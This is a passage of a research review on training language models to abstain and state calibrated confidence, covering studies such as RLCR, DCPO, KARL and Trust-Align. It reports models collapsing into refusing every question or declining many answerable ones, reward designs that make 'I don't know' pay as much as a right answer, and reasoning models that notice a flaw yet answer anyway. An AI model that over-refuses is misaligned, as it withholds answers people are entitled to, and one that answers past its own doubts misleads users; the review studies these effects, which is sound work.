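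Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of incomplete maths problems and less often on another. They saw the same pattern in the DeepSeek model, but the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

They also followed Tülu 3 through its published training stages. SFT and then training on preferred answers improved abstention in most categories, but RLVR, the last stage, reversed some of that improvement. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data had few such questions. Since different stages of one recipe moved abstention in opposite directions, declines in abstention can't be attributed to post-training as a whole.

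This isn't obviously a loss of honesty. A model that misses a missing number and gives the answer it believes has made a reasoning error. But the reasoning models' written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, so in those cases the model had apparently detected a problem and answered anyway. A system prompt that described when to abstain also increased abstention without causing many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but if a few sentences can restore abstention, the models must already have had some of the ability.

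### Repairing it with unanswerable problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did the training themselves, so they could change one factor at a time. They used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After the training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

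They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition, making one vague, or adding a contradiction. The table gives percentages after standard training and after training with the 10% mix.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable maths | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Correct on MATH-500 | Correct on AMC23 |
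|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and their accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 points across the study's five tests of answerable problems. The results look worst on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so even the 10-point drop is a difference of four problems. That drop occurred in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had hardly learned to refuse maths problems, so it is unlikely to come from extra refusals and could plausibly be noise.

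The reward shows why some cost is likely. A model earns 1 point for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and let *p* be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*) × *p*. Refusing is better when

*u* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

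In standard training every problem is answerable, so *u* is 0 and refusing never helps. With the 10% mix, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart would have *u* = 0.1 for every problem, and would do best to refuse any that it had less than a one-in-nine chance of solving. With a 50% mix, it would do best to refuse everything it wasn't certain to solve. Real models can partly tell the difference, which reduces the loss of accuracy on answerable problems, but the loss should still tend to grow with the share of unanswerable ones. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every mix, so the loss isn't inevitable.

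The high refusal rates on factual questions are harder to interpret, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. Shi, Zhao and Song take the result as evidence that the models, which had trained only on maths, had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Testing Qwen on ordinary trivia as well would show whether it could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The training examples also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites by hand and found that about 13% were faulty. Some of those problems may still have been solvable, in which case the training rewarded the model for refusing them.

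### Does fine-tuning destroy the sense of what a model knows?

SFT on question-answering data can do similar damage. If every example ends in a confident answer, the model gets no training in abstaining. New facts in the training data can also make a model less accurate. In a 2024 experiment, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it did, it made more errors on facts it had learned before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. This may be why Yang and colleagues' LLaMA model lost accuracy when they trained it on official answers that were new to it.

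Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, asked whether fine-tuning destroys a model's ability to recognize when it doesn't know something or only stops it from saying so. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to admit ignorance. When they then trained it on examples that included "I don't know" answers, its honesty score recovered substantially within 60 training steps. They concluded that most of the ability had survived, because a model would be unlikely to relearn it that quickly.

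Their second piece of evidence is more direct. They trained simple probes to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question had a false premise. The probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so fine-tuning had largely preserved this part of the internal representation. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information to answer questions. The probes might also be detecting unusual wording in the false-premise questions rather than a representation of the limits of the model's knowledge.

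The repair worked less well than the 60-step figure suggests, because much of what it restored so quickly was a general willingness to refuse. The study's F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. Ordinary repair training raised the average F1 over five tests from 52.0 to 70.6. But if half the questions on a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 66.7. A better sign of self-knowledge is the difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions, which grew only from 31.1 to 33.4 points.

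The same repair lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.65% to 27.05%, a loss of more than a tenth of the model's correct answers. The model could probably still have answered some of those questions correctly, but it had become more likely to refuse in general.

Shi, Wang and colleagues also tried a repair without further training. They looked for neurons that mattered for honesty but not much for HotpotQA, and that the fine-tuning had changed a lot. They restored these neurons to their original values and adjusted them to fit the rest of the model. This raised the average F1 to 72.8 and the difference in refusal rates to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 30.30%. This is better evidence than the 60 steps that honesty and capability can change separately, because the model distinguished more sharply between answerable and unanswerable questions with almost no loss of accuracy.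 By their own estimate, the repair recovers only about a third of the lost honesty. It also doesn't depend entirely on finding the right neurons. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen ones, with the same adjustment, gave an F1 of 65.4 and a difference of 36.3 points, and accuracy fell only to 29.60%.

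## Does training confidence separately from the answer remove the cost?

Training can reduce a model's accuracy even when the best solution to the training objective sacrifices none. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. At the optimum, the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is. But training reaches that optimum, if at all, through many small steps, each based on a handful of sampled answers.

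Most training of this kind uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes every token of an above-average answer more likely. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong eight times out of eight, stating a confidence of 0.9 seven times and 0.2 once. Plain RLVR gives all eight answers a reward of zero, so nothing changes. RLCR gives −0.81 to each of the seven and −0.04 to the eighth. Training then reinforces the whole eighth answer, including its faulty reasoning, exactly as strongly as plain RLVR would reinforce one right answer among seven wrong ones. Much of this may average out over thousands of questions, but it adds noise to the training of the reasoning.

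### Rising confidence under RLVR

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the problem is systematic rather than random. They first trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with plain RLVR, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured only on groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

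Those figures appear to come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. When the model had to write down a confidence number, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363, probably because accuracy had risen from 46.4% to 57.4%. Plain RLVR therefore raised the probabilities the model gave to its words, but its stated confidence moved slightly closer to its accuracy, though it was still far too high.

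Researchers disagree about what causes the overconfidence. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can earn the full reward for correctness either by always giving one right answer with certainty or by varying among several right answers, so the reward allows collapse onto a single answer but doesn't require it. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes the overconfidence to features of GRPO, including the clipping that limits each update and the way it credits every token of a good answer. In the experiments of *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), where models predicted the probability of chance events, clipping made no difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation caused the overconfidence there, and two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models. If that result carries over to maths, some of the overconfidence comes from the choice of algorithm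 and has little to do with training for accuracy.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues then ask what happens when training tries to correct an overconfident model. Take a single question. Let *R* be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and let *φ* be the confidence attached to that output. Averaged over everything the model might write, these give its accuracy *a* and its confidence *c*. A loss *ℓ*(*c*, *a*) penalises the gap between the two. One direction of change in the parameters raises accuracy fastest, and another lowers the calibration loss fastest. The overlap between these directions is

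overlap = −(∂*ℓ*/∂*c*) × Cov(*R*, *φ*)

When the overlap is positive, a small step towards either goal also helps the other. When it is negative, a small step towards one sets the other back. (They measure the overlap by how much each step changes the probabilities of the model's outputs.)

Under the paper's two stated assumptions, the overlap must be negative. The first is that the model is overconfident, so more confidence would increase the calibration loss and ∂*ℓ*/∂*c* is positive. The second is that right outputs carry more confidence on average than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive.

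A model that is right 60% of the time might have a confidence of 0.95 on right outputs and 0.85 on wrong ones. Its average confidence would then be 0.91, far above its 60% accuracy. If training can change only how often each output appears, it can lower that average only by making the model produce more of the wrong outputs.

The derivation has a third assumption, which matters more than the other two. It treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as a fixed target, although accuracy is exactly what the other objective is changing. If the model in the example becomes right 70% of the time, its average confidence rises only to 0.92, and the gap shrinks from 0.31 to 0.22. Training for accuracy has improved calibration. When the loss is the squared gap and the target is free to move, the overlap becomes

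overlap = 2(*c* − *a*) × [Var(*R*) − Cov(*R*, *φ*)]

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance, and this overlap is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict does occur for a method that treats measured accuracy as a fixed label, but accuracy and calibration don't always conflict.

The result also describes only one small step from the model's current state, so it doesn't show where a long training run ends up. It applies only to confidence that is tied to each output, as a word's probability is. A model that writes its confidence as a number can change that number from 0.9 to 0.6 and still give the same answer.

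### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), relies on that last possibility. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence number. DCPO rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness. It rewards the confidence tokens more the closer the number is to a target, and a mask keeps each reward from affecting the other part's tokens. The faulty reasoning in the eight-answer example would therefore get no reward for the modest confidence that followed it.

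The target is the average of the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group of eight. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's share is less noisy than a single answer's correctness because its variance is inversely proportional to group size.

The separation is only partial. The same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so an update to the confidence tokens can still alter the reasoning. The proof that DCPO gives accurate confidence without interfering assumes that the two parts learn independently and that the scoring rule is proper. DCPO scores the absolute gap, which is not a proper scoring rule. If six of eight answers are right, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by always stating 0.875, even though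 it is right 75% of the time.

The method worked well in practice. On five maths tests, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, against 60.4% with plain RLVR and 56.5% with RLCR. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. RLCR reached 0.139, so DCPO's advantage over it was mostly in accuracy. Results were similar on three coding tests, where DCPO averaged 51.5%, plain RLVR 51.4% and RLCR 48.2%.

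Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When they merged the two objectives again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is better evidence for separation than the comparison with RLCR because fewer other things changed. When they trained the confidence off-policy, on text that the current model hadn't written, accuracy fell to 56.3%, so the choice of training text apparently mattered as much as separating the rewards.

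### How large was the cost to begin with?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss from RLCR. Two later studies also compared it with plain RLVR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on one set of maths problems. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and source of training problems as Ma and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on each study's maths tests.

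| Study | Model | Plain RLVR | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9 | 72.7 | −0.2 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 54.8 | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 66.0 | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5 | 52.1 | −7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 56.5 | −3.9 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 65.3 | +1.2 |

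Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Ma and colleagues' figure of 60.4% is for a model that wasn't asked for its confidence. When they asked the same model to state its confidence, its accuracy dropped to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. Damani and colleagues' plain model had to state its confidence during testing. Ma and colleagues didn't include a model trained on correctness alone with the request for confidence already in its prompts, which would settle the matter.

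The difficulty of the tests also matters. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR lost 0.2 points on MATH-500, where plain RLVR scored about 90%, but 9.7 and 5.1 points on two years of the AIME competition. Those two tests together have 60 problems and account for three quarters of the average loss. A larger loss on hard problems would fit the eight-answer example, since a model is more likely to get every sample wrong on them. But Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested on AIME and olympiad problems, and RLCR scored slightly higher than both plain RLVR and DCPO, which scored 64.7%.

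The choice of model also seems to matter, because the losses Lee and Lee reported ranged from 0.6 to 7.4 points under one recipe. Their own method, RL-ARC, reduced most of these losses without separating the rewards. It asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. When the answer is right, the method penalises a gap between the two figures, and when the answer is wrong, it penalises high confidence in the reasoning. Accuracy rose from RLCR's 54.8% to 56.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.1% to 56.7% on the Llama model. Adding more calibration terms should have made the loss worse if such terms always reduced accuracy. The accuracy loss from a combined reward therefore seems specific to particular recipes, and separating the rewards is one of several ways to avoid it.

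### Moving confidence into other weights

Developers can guarantee that accuracy stays the same by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate model to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. The separate model can be a probe or a second language model, which takes a lot of compute.

Damani and colleagues tried both a second model and a probe on the answers of their plain RLVR model. On maths, the second model, which was the same size, matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. On other subjects the second model did worse than RLCR, scoring 0.55 to 0.57, depending on how they trained it, against 0.60. The probe scored 0.65 on maths and 0.53 on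 other subjects. Lee and Lee found the same pattern on Qwen3-8B, where a separate estimator's AUROC fell from 0.83 on maths to 0.57 on other tasks, while RL-ARC's fell only to 0.69.

Ma and colleagues' separate classifier also did poorly, with an ECE of 0.271. Its only inputs were the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so this result is weak evidence about what a probe could have read from the model's internal activity. Ma and colleagues nonetheless took it as a sign that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representation.

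Some probes do transfer to new material. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge tests, and did better than the models' stated confidence. They may not transfer much further than this. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, but not between very different ones.

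Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between a probe and a second model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which developers can switch on or off. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) showed that a thousand graded answers were enough to train a LoRA confidence estimator that beat the paper's baselines. It also found that many models could estimate the confidence of other models' answers. An estimator that can do this probably relies partly on how hard the question looks, which isn't self-knowledge.

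In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) further reduced the need for graded answers. They first trained the added weights to predict how often a model's sampled answers would agree with each other, which requires no answer key. They then adjusted the prediction using 1,000 questions with known answers. This reached about 98% of the performance they got with more than 560,000 graded questions.

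If confidence is trained only in added weights, the model answers exactly as it did before when those weights are switched off, but it may not be able to answer when they are on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports that a network with added weights trained only to predict accuracy could no longer answer questions while using them. The guarantee that answers stay the same therefore depends on running the model twice, once with the added weights for the confidence and once without them for the answer.

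A separate estimator can also go out of date. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, trained added weights on early versions of a model and tested them on later versions that had seen more text. For Olmo 3 32B on trivia, the AUROC was 0.860 over all questions. On questions that one later version got right and another got wrong, it was 0.688, compared with 0.827 for weights trained on the later versions themselves. Copying an early version's confidence scores, without looking at the later versions, still gave about 0.83 over all questions, because what a model knows mostly stays the same from one version to the next. An estimator can therefore score well overall while missing changes in what the model knows.

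### What the trained confidence tracks

Protecting accuracy is of limited use if the model's confidence is poor, and it often remains poor after training. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, before training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so rarely used values hardly change. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one hard maths test than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. DCPO was also less well calibrated outside maths, with an ECE of 0.32 on other subjects compared with 0.12 on maths.

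DCPO worked better when the model was first fine-tuned on its own answers, relabeled with a balanced spread of confidence values. In this step, the model learned how to reason only from the right answers and how confident to be from all of them. Starting DCPO from this model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on subjects other than maths from 0.32 to 0.17, while maths accuracy barely changed, from 64.7% to 64.8%.

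Yax and colleagues asked what such training teaches. They gave 10 open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and trained added weights and a probe to predict, before answering, the probability that the original model would assign to the right option. They kept whole topics out of the training data. On those topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models had put into words. (Some of that difference may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number.)

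They then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly across the options. Accuracy and consistency usually agree, but a model that reliably picks the same wrong option has high consistency and low accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model was highly confident on many questions that it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

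The explanation seems to be distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, while the held-out medical topics were new. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency too. Across about 38,600 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. The researchers suggest that near the training data, a model has learned how often it is right, much as an outside observer could, while elsewhere its confidence depends on how consistent its answers are. The study tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

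Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the training. Confidence that matches how consistently a model gives an answer is honest, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer really is sure of it. But a user who wants to know when the model is wrong gets no warning of such a mistake on an unfamiliar subject, even if developers have completely separated the confidence from the answer.

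## Does teaching a model to say "I don't know" cost it right answers?

A model can state its confidence and still give an answer, but when it abstains, it gives no answer. If the answer would have been right, accuracy falls. In recent experiments, models trained to abstain have lost anywhere from about one right answer in a hundred to every right answer they had.

Most of these experiments give a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. This applies the penalty rule from fairer tests to training. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

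The rule itself causes some loss of right answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right on average. With λ = 1, it does best to decline the harder 50, which leaves 45 right and 5 wrong. Its free-answer accuracy is then 15 points lower, even though it has forgotten nothing. A model that could tell which of the harder questions it would get wrong would decline only 35 of them and keep all 60 right answers. The loss therefore depends partly on the threshold and partly on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training can also make a model worse at answering the questions, which is a real loss of capability.

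### Why runs collapse into abstaining

Most of these runs use GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with the others in its group. On a hard question, the model might write seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". With λ = 1, the rewards are −1 seven times and 0 once, so the average is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The abstention is 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and each wrong answer is 0.38 below it. The update makes abstaining much more likely but reinforces no right answer, because the group doesn't contain one.

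Training can reinforce abstention even when the group contains a right answer. With one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention is above average and training reinforces it along with the right answer. As abstentions become more common, the model samples fewer answers and is less likely to find a right one. Once all eight replies are abstentions, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

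Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They sampled groups of answers from a Llama model and a Qwen model on two trivia datasets. Among the groups from which a model could learn anything about abstaining, the most common kind contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. They then trained with TruthRL, a 2025 method that uses the three-valued reward with λ = 1. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried, and at the smallest batch size the model soon abstained on every question.

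GRPO's scoring also means that a tiny reward for abstaining can do as much harm as a large one. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's reward is 2.65 standard deviations above average whatever the value of λ. This probably explains a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for refusing. With no reward for refusing, the model got 49.3% of questions right across three tests. With a reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right.

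With that reward, refusing gives a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The model ended up with an average reward of about 0.05, when it could have earned nearly ten times that. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to search gets most questions wrong, and in a group without a right answer, a refusal worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as a right answer worth 1 would have been. Zhang and colleagues add that writing a refusal is much easier than carrying out a long search.

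The collapse depended on the model's starting point. In other runs, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 search transcripts from a larger model, so it could already find many answers. None of those runs collapsed. Even when refusing earned 0.8 points, the model refused only 44.1% of questions and got 42.6% right.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that a heavy penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering. They tested their method, Reinforced Hesitation, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. A small Qwen model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle, for an average reward of 0. The model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 when graded with the same penalty of 20. Training with λ = 20 therefore missed a much better policy that the model could have learned.

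In other cases, total abstention is close to the best a weak model can do. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 4B and IBM's Granite 2B on four-option medical exam questions, keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varying the reward for abstaining. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
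|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for declining was 0.3, Granite declined every question and earned 0.30 per question. It would have earned about 0.32 by answering only the roughly one-fifth of questions that it answered when the reward was 0. Declining everything therefore lowered its reward by only about 0.02 per question, but it lowered its accuracy by 49 points. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, and it still gave most of those correct answers. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear in both models.

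### Avoiding the collapse

Gao and colleagues address this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers sampled for the same question. If any of them is right, they treat the question as known and give an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention earns +1.

This rule lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose the model samples eight replies, one of which is an abstention, and each of the other seven has probability *p* of being right. The abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷. Answering instead would earn +1 with probability *p*. These probabilities are equal at *p* ≈ 0.2, so answering is the better choice when the chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL.

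The new reward doesn't remove the trap, since it still reinforces the abstention in a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". So Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group without a right answer causes no update. The other half use the new reward, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

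| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to abstain when unsure) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL scored 13.6 points lower in accuracy than a model rewarded only for right answers, and it lost 7.9 of those points in the second stage of training. Gao and colleagues describe that stage as turning wrong answers into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy", and KARL finished 4.0 points above the untrained model. But reinforcement learning on these questions raises accuracy by itself, so the model rewarded only for right answers is a better comparison. Gao and colleagues didn't report accuracy when the model is forced to answer, so it isn't clear how many of the missing answers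 it could still have given.

The first stage had to mix the two rewards. When it rewarded only right answers on every question, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

Declining also spread to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, the Llama model trained with TruthRL declined to answer 28.1% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. When trained with KARL instead, it declined to answer 11.3%, and its accuracy fell only to 62.5%. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose slightly with both methods.

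Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first measure *p*, the share of attempts in which an ordinary search agent gets the question right. Refusing then earns 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the agent gets right half the time earns 0.13, so answering is much better. If the agent gets it right a quarter of the time, refusing earns 0.24, so refusing and answering are about equally good. A second term lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more often than the measured shares predict.

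With this setting, the agent trained from the fine-tuned model got 52.9% of questions right and refused 19.2%. The same model trained without a reward for refusing got 55.2% right. Rewarding refusals therefore lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 28%. When training started from scratch, the loss in accuracy was 3.4 points.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied only the penalty λ when training Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, and a moderate value worked well. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so errors fell by almost half while accuracy fell by one point. With λ = 10, it got 62.9% right and 2.75% wrong. The answers it gave up between λ = 1 and λ = 10 were about 88% right as a group. At λ = 10, answering increases the expected reward only when the chance of being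 right is above 91%, so the reward favored declining them as a group.

A run that seems to have collapsed into abstaining can also recover. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% of them by step 300. It kept abstaining on the hard puzzles more than 95% of the time.

### Withheld answers and lost answers

The oldest methods in this field used supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning finds the training questions a model is unsure of, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and then fine-tunes the model. Yang and colleagues' apology training in 2023 was similar. They based their claim of a low "tax" on helpfulness scores, which are weak evidence of how many known answers a model withholds.

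R-Tuning has performed poorly in later tests. When Gao and colleagues reran it on Llama, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3% because the model declined 87.8% of the questions. R-Tuning sets its list of questions the model doesn't know before training starts, so it can't correct a model that begins to decline too many.

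Jha and colleagues used the same kind of fine-tuning as a warm-up for reinforcement learning, and it seems to have seriously hurt accuracy on MATH. Granite originally got 49.6% of the problems right. After the warm-up and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.95 for abstaining, almost as low as the reward for an error, it abstained on only 5.4% of problems but got just 25.2% right. Even if it had solved every problem it declined, it would have reached only 30.6%. Runs with slightly higher rewards for abstaining gave similar results, so the small test set probably doesn't explain the drop. Jha and colleagues attribute it to the warm-up, after which about 60% of the model's replies were abstentions.

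A fall in accuracy can also come almost entirely from withheld answers. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about the game Minecraft, supplying five passages from the game's wiki with each question. 300 of the questions were about features added after the date of the wiki copy, so a model should say that it doesn't know. Two of the models were versions of Trust-Align, whose developers had trained Qwen2.5 models to answer only from the supplied documents and otherwise abstain.

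Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was made from. But it attempted 43.6% of the answerable questions, and accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. For the 7B version, correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

Thakur and colleagues note that on the questions they attempted, the Trust-Align models were about as accurate as the original models: 52.2% against 50.3% for the 3B pair, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the 7B pair. However, these figures cover different sets of questions, because the originals attempted nearly everything, including many questions that Trust-Align skipped. The study also reports how the originals did on the skipped questions. Those results imply that the original 3B model scored about 56.7% on the roughly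 305 questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted, 4.5 points more than Trust-Align did. For the 7B pair, the original's lead is about 8 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from declined questions, but the answers themselves also got somewhat worse. Part of the reason may be that Trust-Align learned not to use its own knowledge, even though DeclineCraft allows it.

That mismatch explains few of the abstentions. The five supplied passages included the right one for 91.0% of the answerable questions, yet the models declined to answer more than half of them.

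In the same study, most of an apparent training effect came from the prompt. Abstain-R1 3B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. When Thakur and colleagues gave the untrained model Abstain-R1's prompt, it correctly abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The prompt therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained in correct abstention. Training added the other 12 and reduced attempts by less than 3 points.

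In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with a method called Binary RAR, then gave them forced-answer tests. During training, a second model compares each reply with web pages and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer.

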